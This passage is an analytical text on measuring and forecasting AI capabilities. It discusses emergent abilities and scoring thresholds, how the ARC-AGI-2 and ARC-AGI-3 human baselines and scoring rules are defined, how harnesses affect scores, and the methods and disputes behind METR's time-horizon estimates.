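The gains in the middle column shrink slightly with each row, while the right-hand column stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect. On 100 questions, the model in the first row has a 55% chance of getting none right, and its developers might conclude that it lacks the ability altogether.

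Even single-step multiple-choice questions can produce a jump, because the usual rule gives full credit if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability and none otherwise. With two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 45% to 55% changes the model's answer from wrong to right. If every question were like this, the model's score would jump from 0 to 100%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the general mechanism as a smoothly changing hidden score that passes a threshold.

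Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models of four sizes. On two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, the share of exactly correct answers jumped as the models got larger. When they rescored the same answers by how many corrections each one needed, the improvement was smooth. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models got more answers exactly right than expected by chance. On BIG-bench, more than 92% of the abilities that Jason Wei had labelled emergent appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. That percentage would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-bench tasks scored by those two rules, since widely used rules will account for many jumps anyway.

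They then created jumps on purpose. Small image-recognition networks improved smoothly at recognizing handwritten digits, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly when the networks got credit only for recognizing every digit in a set correctly.

### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They warned that exact match can hide gradual improvement, and showed that on six BIG-bench tasks larger models assigned more probability to the right answers even while their scores remained near chance. But they considered the lack of partial credit an incomplete explanation at best, because jumps also appeared on many classification tasks, such as WiC. They also could not use the gradual improvement to predict the model size at which a score would start to rise. Jason Wei's later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, lists the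 difficulty of extrapolating from smaller models as one reason the jumps are notable. Schaeffer and colleagues stated that they were not claiming that emergent abilities cannot exist.

Later work found jumps that a change of scoring does not remove. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, even when performance was scored on a continuous scale. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a more extreme case, an artificial retrieval task that a network cannot solve unless it has a minimum number of layers. This is a counterexample to the view that all jumps come from the scoring, but because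 the task was built to need a certain depth, it provides little evidence of how common such limits are.

Sudden jumps may also come from chance in training. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained models of the same size from different random seeds and found that on some tasks the results fell into two groups, one that had learned the skill and one that had not. As size increased, the share of successful runs grew gradually. The result also held for continuous measures of loss. If 10% of runs succeed at one size, 40% at the next and 80% at the third, the most likely outcome for a company that trains one model of each size is two failures and then a success. With a different seed, the jump could come earlier or later. Most of the evidence for emergence comes from large models that developers trained only once, so nobody knows how much of it depended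 on luck.

Given these findings, loss is often a better quantity to extrapolate than model size. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a correlation of about −0.95 between a related measure of text prediction and benchmark scores, across 31 language models and 12 benchmarks. A forecast based on a correlation over many benchmarks can still be wrong about when a particular ability will appear, especially if that ability has a threshold like those Du and colleagues found.

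### When the whole answer has to be right

For many uses, the jump is what matters. Someone who needs the sum of two numbers can't use an answer with nine of its ten digits correct, and a program with one fatal error doesn't run. A model whose success rate per step rises from 80% to 95% goes from completing a ten-step job one time in nine to three times in five, which may be enough to make it useful. If a person checks each step and fixes the mistakes, the same improvement cuts the average number of corrections per job from 2 to 0.5, and the per-step score describes the benefit better.

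The per-step score cannot simply replace the score for whole answers, because the conversion depends on how mistakes are distributed. With ten steps per answer and an accuracy of 0.9 per step, 35% of answers are fully correct if mistakes are independent, 90% if the mistakes all fall in the same tenth of the answers, and none if every answer contains exactly one mistake. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that independence is not realistic, although it matched the arithmetic results fairly well. An agent that notices and corrects its own mistakes would also do better than the formula predicts.

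A forecast about complete answers should therefore resolve on complete answers, but the forecaster should extrapolate from the error rate, after checking how it has related to complete-answer scores so far. Extrapolating from the scores themselves can mislead in both directions. A forecaster who sees 0.6% may wrongly conclude that the ability is far away. One who sees 11%, 35% and 60% in successive years may add another 25 points and expect 85% the next year, then a perfect score soon after. If the error rate keeps halving each year, the next results are 78%, 88% and 94%, and going from 60% to 99% takes between five and six years.

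## ARC-AGI: how the human score of 100% was defined

The ARC-AGI puzzles, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, also give credit only for complete answers. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop created to run the benchmark, looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI systems, and it publishes a human score of 100% next to the scores of AI models. In ARC-AGI-2, the 100% means that at least two people solved each task, and in ARC-AGI-3 it is based on how many moves successful players needed, so in neither case is it the score of an average participant.

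### Two solvers for every puzzle

Two people attempted the private tasks of the original benchmark, scoring 97% and 98% and solving every task between them, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). For the second version, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tested 407 people with varied occupations and paid them $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. A task could enter the benchmark only if at least two participants solved it within two attempts. About a third of the candidate tasks had more than one test grid, and for those it was enough for two people to each solve one of the grids. The foundation excluded the remaining tasks as too challenging, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), ARC Prize's summary of the paper.

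The human score of 100% follows from this rule. Any task that would have lowered the score was ineligible, so it would be 100% whether the average participant solved 90% of the tasks or 30%. An individual could match it only by solving all 120 tasks in a test set. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, reports no known case of this on the semi-private set, which ARC Prize uses for its leaderboard.

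The analysis also estimates that the average participant solved 48% to 53% of the semi-private tasks they attempted. On average, nine or ten people attempted each task and about 4.8 solved it. ARC Prize's publications contain several higher averages.

| Human score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 100% | Tasks that at least two people solved |
| 75% | Successful attempts on the selected tasks, averaged by task |
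| 66% | Successful attempts on individual test grids |
| 62% | The same, including candidate tasks that ARC Prize later rejected |
| 60% | The "average" human panel at the benchmark's launch |
| 53% or lower | The LessWrong estimate |

The 60% figure is the most relevant of these for comparison with AI, because ARC Prize (2025) states in its launch announcement that it applies to the semi-private set. The LessWrong analysis suggests that the 75% mostly reflects the easier training tasks. Its own estimate may be too low, because it is based on nine or ten people trying each task. Chollet and colleagues recorded 13,405 attempts on 1,848 test grids, or 7.3 per grid. If the semi-private tasks had the same number, 4.8 solvers per task would be 66%, and with eight attempts per task it would be 60%. An average between 50% and 66% fits the published data.

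A new group of people might do worse on the same tasks, because ARC Prize used the first group's results to choose them. If only one person in nine can solve a task, there is a 26% chance that at least two of nine testers will solve it. The task then enters the benchmark with a recorded success rate of at least 22%, twice the true rate. The payment scheme, however, may have lowered the first group's scores. Participants had a fixed 90 minutes and earned $5 per success, so they could earn more by skipping hard tasks than by working on them.

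The LessWrong analysis also considered whether the average was low because some tasks have several equally good answers, so that solvers find the official one only by luck. AI results have since made this less likely to be the main cause. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September 2026, reports a score of 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2. No system could score that high if a large share of the tasks depended on luck, unless training on similar puzzles had taught it which answers the designers prefer. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that leading models have trained on many such puzzles.

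In May 2025, no leading model had passed 5% on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-5.2 later scored 52.9%, about equal to LessWrong's estimate of the average participant's score (53%) and below ARC Prize's (75%). A version of Google's Gemini then reached 85%, above every average in the table. By March 2026, The Decoder, a technology news site, was describing the benchmark as effectively saturated. The choice between 53% and 75% therefore moves the date of "human level" by less than a year, but even Astra scores below the 100% line.

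### How an ARC-AGI-3 score is calculated

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and gets no instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. Each game has a series of levels, each unlocked by completing the one before. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it takes. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a model's reasoning between moves doesn't lower its score, however long it takes.

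ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets out the calculation. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, or the slower of the middle two if their number is even. The score for a completed level is

level score = (human baseline actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 115%. A level that the AI doesn't complete scores zero. (The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* limits the ratio before squaring it, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text also gives 115%.) The game score is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. It cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The total score is the plain average over all games.

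An invented game with five levels shows how the parts combine.

| Level | Human baseline | AI actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 115% (capped) | 1 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 56% | 3 | 1.69 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 50 | not completed | 0% | 5 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 5.84, and dividing by the total weight of 15 gives a game score of 39%. The AI completed 80% of the levels, but the weights reduce that to 67%, and the efficiency rule then reduces it further to 39%.

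*ARC-AGI-3* gives reasons for both adjustments. The first levels count for less because they are tutorials that a player can sometimes pass by chance. The foundation squares the ratio of human to AI actions because the simple ratio would give half credit to an AI that needed twice as many actions as a person, which it considered too generous.

Squaring also magnifies any change in the human baseline. Suppose an AI takes 20 actions to complete a level. If the baseline is 10 actions, it scores (10/20)² = 25%. If the baseline is 16, it scores (16/20)² = 64%. Raising the baseline by 60% multiplies the score by 2.56, even though the AI played identically.

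### The April 2026 revision

At launch, the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 was the second-best of about ten first-time players, and scores on each level were capped at 100% (The Decoder, *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*). In April 2026, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median player and raised the cap to 115%.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives a reason for each change. On at least one level, an early blind choice could rule out the lowest possible number of actions. With a baseline as strict as the second-best player's performance, one unlucky guess could dominate the result. Under the old cap, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%, because the good levels could not make up for the bad one.

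ARC Prize reports that the two changes together raised scores by only 0.5 percentage points. One reason is that a level the AI never completes scores zero under any baseline. The next table covers a six-level game in which the baseline rises from 10 to 16 actions on every level and the AI needs 20 actions on each level it completes.

| Levels completed | Score with baseline 10 | Score with baseline 16 | Gain in points |
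|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 1.2% | 3.0% | 1.9 |
| 3 of 6 | 7.1% | 18.3% | 11.1 |
| 6 of 6 | 25% | 64% | 39 |

The best models scored under 1% at launch, so they had zeros in most games, which a new baseline would not change. A model that finishes every game but takes more actions than the best people could gain tens of points from the same revision. A model that needs fewer actions than the second-best player would gain almost nothing, because its scores are at the maximum under either baseline.

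Strong models seem to be closer to that last case than to the slow finisher. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an agent called SARBLOH on the public games. In one run, SARBLOH completed 143 of 183 levels and matched or beat the human baseline on 66% of those, but it scored only 59.4%, mainly because of the levels it missed. Changing the baseline could help only on the third of completed levels where SARBLOH was slower than people. For an agent like this, the revision would probably add more than half a point but far less than 39.

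The figure of 0.5 points is hard to explain in the case of human players. ARC Prize says it applies to "both humans and AI", but people complete many more levels than the launch models did. Replacing the second-best player with the median player as the baseline should have raised people's scores noticeably, unless those two players usually took nearly the same number of actions. ARC Prize doesn't show how it calculated the figure.

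The published model scores don't settle the matter. The Decoder lists launch scores of 0.25% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 0.26% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, while the April version of *ARC-AGI-3* lists 0.50% and 0.20%. The new rules cannot lower the score for any level, since the median player never takes fewer actions than the second-best. GPT-5.4's score still fell, so something besides the scoring must have changed for that model.

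Under the higher cap, an AI can score 100% without matching the median player's efficiency on every level. ARC Prize writes that a score of 100% means the AI has matched or beaten that efficiency on every level, but this was only guaranteed under the old cap, with the second-best player as the reference. In a five-level game, an AI that scores 115% on each of the first four levels needs only 70% on the fifth to average 100%, so it can take about 20% more actions than the baseline on the hardest level.

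### How many people finished

ARC Prize states that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3, meaning that at least two people finished each game. It does not publish an overall completion rate, but its table of the 25 public games lists attempts and successes for each. These add up to 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42%. One game accounts for 54 of the attempts, and without it the rate is 45%. All ten players finished the easiest game, and two of fourteen finished the hardest. The rate is probably lower on the semi-private games that determine official scores, because ARC Prize designed those to be harder for people as well as for AI.

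Some of the failures may reflect limited patience. Players had 20 to 30 minutes per game, but half of the unsuccessful attempts ended within six minutes. Players earned $5 for finishing a game, on top of a fixed fee of more than $100, so giving up cost them little.

These failures don't affect the baseline, which reflects only the people who completed each level. (METR also uses only successful human attempts for its time horizons.) In a game called sp80, two of twelve players completed the sixth and final level. The baseline for that level comes from the slower of those two, who still got further than ten of the twelve players. A median over all twelve would be undefined, because most didn't complete the level. The final level, where the baseline is most selective, also has the largest weight.

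An average participant would therefore score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. momom2, a LessWrong user who read values off the paper's charts with the help of an AI model, estimated the average at between 40% and 80%. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but 48% is plausible because 42% of attempts reached the end and many others earned partial credit.

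### What the action count rewards

momom2 objects that the metric guarantees a high human score and punishes anything below it. People get 100% by definition, squaring shrinks the score of any slower player, and the weights favour the levels that AI systems are least likely to reach. The result is most informative about systems that are already close to human performance. For the launch models this criticism seems fair. A score of 0.3% could not distinguish a system that understood nothing from one that understood the early levels and played them slowly.

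The limit on actions may have made that worse. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has taken five times as many actions on a level as the human baseline. The foundation calls the effect on scores negligible, because a level completed that slowly would earn less than 4%. But completing it would also unlock the next level, which has a greater weight and which the model might have played better.

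ARC Prize counts actions because it defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. A program that tries every move might eventually finish a game without understanding it, and would get full marks if only completion were scored. A system that takes fewer actions also needs less experience, and takes fewer risks, to learn the rules. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models began to finish the games. It could discover that this was wrong only because it had measured efficiency.

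The measure counts actions and no other resource. In its best-scoring configuration, GPT-6 Astra cost $18,817 to run on the 55 semi-private games, or about $340 per game. Human testers cost about $13 per attempted game, plus the $5 bonus for finishing. Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful player but cost roughly twenty times as much.

### The same model with two harnesses

A model needs a harness to play these games, which is software that passes it each screen, keeps its notes and sends its moves to the game. ARC Prize initially required a minimal harness for its official leaderboard, with the same short prompt for every model and no tools. It wanted to measure the model's intelligence and exclude the skill of people who write software for one benchmark.

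*ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that a Duke University team developed on three public games, LS20, FT09 and VC33. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, TR87, but left it at 0% on BP35. The foundation concluded that gains from such a harness don't carry over to unfamiliar games. The example only partly supports this, because the harness apparently helped with one new game and failed on another. The Decoder calls TR87 a known environment, but it isn't one of the three games the paper lists.

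OpenAI raised a different objection in July 2026, after its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official leaderboard. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI turned on two general API settings, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarizes old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games then rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output.

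Chollet accepted much of this. In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can use. Using different settings for different companies could make comparisons between models less equal, but he considered this acceptable if the settings and costs were clearly reported.

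When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with both the standard harness and the provider's harness. By then the standard harness let a model carry forward notes of its own choosing. The provider's harness keeps the hidden reasoning and summarizes long histories. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, gives the model's scores on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort.

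| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. Changing only the harness shifts the score by 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort. Astra scores higher at its lowest effort setting with the provider's harness than at its highest with the standard harness.

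With the provider's harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The total score can't reflect this margin because each game's score is capped at 100%. An AI that used 51.7% fewer actions on every level would still beat a baseline of half as many actions, so returning to the stricter baseline, the second-best player, would probably lower Astra's score only slightly.

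Whether the standard-harness result counts as human level depends more on the choice of baseline. The score of 62.7% is far below the official human score of 100%, but above OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester. That estimate comes from the public games, and the semi-private ones are harder for people too, so the average tester is unlikely to do much better on them. If "human level" means the average participant, Astra probably reached it with both harnesses.

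### Which score counts

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. OpenAI's launch page lists the two figures in the same row and mentions Astra's harness in a footnote. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrects the outlet's earlier coverage, points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness. That is still eight times Sol's score, but comparing results from different harnesses overstates the gain by 37 points.

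The Next Web also notes that the 99.9% score belongs to a model and its supporting software together. This is true of every score in the table, since the standard harness is also software and its memory rules affect the result just as much. ARC Prize now reports scores from both the standard harness and the provider's harness because it thinks they measure different things. The standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, in which the foundation believes a future AGI should succeed. The provider's harness shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it.

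The provider's harness seems fairer for comparing the model with people. Human testers had no notepad or programming tools, but they could remember their thinking from one move earlier, and a model can't do that if the harness deletes its reasoning. Giving the model tools would change the comparison again. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a harness called PRO-LONG, in which the model wrote its own maze solvers and search programs, and treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

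A score on these games is not proof of AGI, whatever the harness. ARC Prize declines to call Astra AGI because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result impressive but expects many problems on open-ended tasks.

A forecasting question about ARC-AGI-3 needs to specify the harness as well as the score. For example, a question written in March 2026 might ask when an AI will score 85%. Astra passed that level in September with the provider's harness but missed it by 22 points with the standard one. Specifying "the official score" would not have settled which result counted, because ARC Prize reported one harness in March and two by September. The resolution criteria would also need to name the set of games and the version of the scoring rules.

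The best score with ARC Prize's own harness rose from under 1% in March to 30.2% in July (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5) and 62.7% in September. At that pace, the choice of harness would probably make a difference of months to when the best score reaches 85%, which could still change the outcome of a forecasting question that closes at the end of the year.

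## METR's time horizon: human working time as the scale

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, compares models with people by how long a task takes a skilled person, whereas ARC-AGI-3 counts moves. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model often finishes much faster than the person would, so the horizon doesn't measure how long a model can work alone.

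Unlike a percentage, this scale has no upper limit, which makes it attractive to forecasters. In early 2025 the best public model had a horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. METR's horizons have usually been uncertain by a factor of two or more in each direction. For most forecasts, that uncertainty matters less than the doubling time, which METR originally estimated at about seven months.

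### From task times to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks range from those that take a person a few seconds, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password, to those that take about 30 hours. METR paid contractors with an average of five years' experience to attempt most of the longer tasks while being timed, and its staff did the shortest ones. Each of thirteen models released between 2019 and 2025 then attempted each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure.

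For each model, METR fits a curve that relates success to human time:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The probability of success follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of *t* and is one half when *t* equals *h*. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, *h* was 59 minutes, and its published horizons imply a β of about 1. With these values, the curve gives an 80% chance of success on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour one.

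Many tasks are variants of one another, such as making a 3×3 crossword and a 5×5 one. To stop a large family of variants from dominating the fit, METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line to the points. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled every 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days from a bootstrap that resampled task families, tasks and attempts. Extending the line gave a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

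A model can succeed consistently on some tasks close in length to its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when it came out. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

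### Whose hours count

Suppose one contractor finishes a task in one hour and another takes four. The ordinary average is 2.5 hours, but METR uses the geometric mean, which is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. Kwa (2026), in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, estimates that ordinary averages would make METR's task times about 25% longer, as in this example. Every model's horizon would also rise by about 25%.

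Like ARC Prize, METR leaves out the people who failed. On the longer tasks, 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. Kwa defends the choice by saying that contractors often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Still, a contractor who gives up after six hours has shown that the task takes that person longer than that. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. In both choices, METR took the option that makes AI look less capable.

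The choice of people makes a larger difference and probably works in the other direction. Kwa and colleagues found that, on a small set of real issues in METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintain it. A one-hour horizon on the contractors' scale would be 3 to 12 minutes on the maintainers' scale. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project yet.

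The longest tasks often have no measured human time. When METR (2026) released an enlarged set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a research note for METR, Barry (2026) found that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. The highest estimates are the most likely to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower their 50% horizons by about 30%, although Barry could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

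### Fitting the curve

Until March 2026, METR's calculation contained a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. The penalty pulled β towards zero and made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model succeeds at most tasks in the set, so a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which lengthens the estimated horizon. Correcting the mistake cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

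Failures on easy tasks can also lengthen a strong model's horizon. Barry changed the results of Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon in March 2026, so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better. Under the logistic curve, a strong model should almost never fail a very easy task. When Opus 4.6 does fail one, the fitted curve flattens and extends further towards longer tasks, where there is little data to constrain it. Other reasonable curves that Barry tried lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%.

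A few tasks can affect the horizon estimate as much as the formula does. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that reduction came from a handful of machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems.

The time horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 59 minutes at 50% success and about 15 minutes at 80%. Someone delegating work would usually care more about the 80% figure, and Kwa points out that some work needs success rates above 98% before automating it is worthwhile. METR can't estimate a 99% horizon, because that would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves. The growth rate barely depends on the success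 rate. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 213 days at 80% success and 212 days at 50%, though these results aren't independent because the same two-parameter curve produces both.

### New tasks, new doubling times

In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number of long ones. On the new set, the estimated horizon of GPT-4's November 2023 version fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. Lower horizons for old models and higher ones for new models make the trend steeper.

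| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly tests the new tasks, because METR kept its old estimates for the three earliest models. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and it had no strict rule for selecting them, but it still considers the new set an improvement.

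The starting year changes the doubling time even more than the tasks do. On the new tasks, the doubling time is 196 days when measured from 2019 and 89 days when measured from 2024. The post *METR Time Horizons* argues that the acceleration is real, with growth rising from about 3 times a year before 2024 to about 10 times a year. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. METR's figure for November 2026 was a doubling every 3.6 months, which is equivalent to growth of 10 times a year, so growth had not slowed by then. Epoch AI found that several other measures of capability also accelerated when reasoning models appeared in 2024, but it cautions that the acceleration may be smaller where answers are hard to check. The evidence favours giving recent models more weight, at least in forecasts about software and mathematics.

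### When ten times longer is not ten times harder

On METR's chart, going from 3 minutes to 30 takes up as much space as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether the two steps are equally hard for AI. They used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and replaced METR's assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Their version is

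log-odds of success = ability − β × f(log t)

where *f* can be any smooth curve that never falls. (The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) If METR's assumption were right, *f* would be a straight line. Instead it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A 20-minute task is hardly harder for AI than a 3-minute one, so going from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

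Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's did, mainly for GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two sets of curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each model's ability without converting it into minutes, the rescaled estimates almost exactly matched METR's horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of growing ability even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

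This reassurance applies only to the lengths for which tasks exist. Difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line beyond 30 hours. If there is another flat stretch between a week and a month, models could cross it in one release. If the curve gets steeper there instead, the same improvement in ability would add fewer hours than before.

### Four curves that fit equally well

METR estimates each model's horizon separately and then fits the trend. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated the horizons and the trend together in one statistical model, which also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. Moss tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. All four fit the results about equally well, but they give different dates for when the 50% horizon will reach a month or 125 years. The 125-year threshold comes from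 the team behind *AI 2027*, whose forecasts use it for an AI that fully automates coding.

| Growth of ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (constant doubling time) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

Excluding the curve that levels off, the choice of shape moves the nearer date by ten months and the farther one by two and a half years. METR staff replied that results going back to 2019 favour a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law, but adding those older results changed Moss's findings little. METR also prefers the straight line because it fitted the 2019–2025 horizons much better than a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. That is evidence against the hyperbola, but milder acceleration remains possible.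 Kwa notes that in the *AI 2027* team's model, the assumed amount of acceleration can move the arrival of automated coding anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

Moss also concluded that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. If a model has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty for its length, an easier task might raise the chance to 95%, while one harder by the same amount might lower it to 45%. Those two chances average 70%, so the model needs shorter tasks to average 80%. Averaging over all tasks of a given length, Moss calculated an 80% horizon of 0.8 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with METR's 15 minutes.

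This finding is weaker than the one about shapes. METR staff replied that their curve already includes the variation because they fit it to every task of a given length, not to an average one. Moss also treated researchers' guesses about task times as exact, so a bad guess makes a task look unusually hard or easy. A statistician who works with METR handled guessed and measured times separately and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. Moss acknowledged that proper estimates would require modelling the human times as well.

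The dispute affects forecast dates less than it affects descriptions of today's models. Moss's stricter definition delays the forecast date for a one-month time horizon at 80% success by 11 to 20 months, depending on the shape of the trend.

### 444 billion minutes or 36

A fixed success rate may be an odd standard for human-level performance, since people fail long tasks too. METR's method gives its own contractors a 50% horizon of 98 minutes, shorter than GPT-5's. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a human-relative horizon, the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than the contractors. GPT-5's was about 4.5 hours, because its success rate fell faster with task length than the contractors' did.

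The point where the two curves cross is given by

log₂(horizon) = (model's intercept − human intercept) / (model's slope − human slope)

where the intercept is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task, and the slope is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. The human slope was 0.38. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a slope of 0.58 and a human-relative horizon of 440 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 had a slope of 0.40, almost parallel to the human curve, and its horizon came out at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. Had its slope been 0.41, the horizon would have been roughly a century. The post itself warns against taking the number literally.

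It also tries a stronger human baseline. METR has long discounted its contractors' success rates because they had little incentive to persist with long tasks. The contractors' curve gives them a 22% chance of completing a 16-hour task. If better-motivated people had a 50% chance, Opus 4.5's horizon would be 35.9 minutes, less than a ten-billionth of the first horizon estimate.

Yet the projected date for overtaking people at every task length moves only from September to December 2026. With 80% human reliability, it becomes April 2027. In a later comment, the post's author described the first shift as one from early to late 2026. The shifts are small because the post fits a hyperbola to these horizons, and the curve is almost vertical near its end, so even an enormous change in the horizon shifts the date only slightly. With a constant doubling time of 1.9 months, the post's estimate for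 an exponential trend, the same change in the horizon would have moved a date by more than five years.

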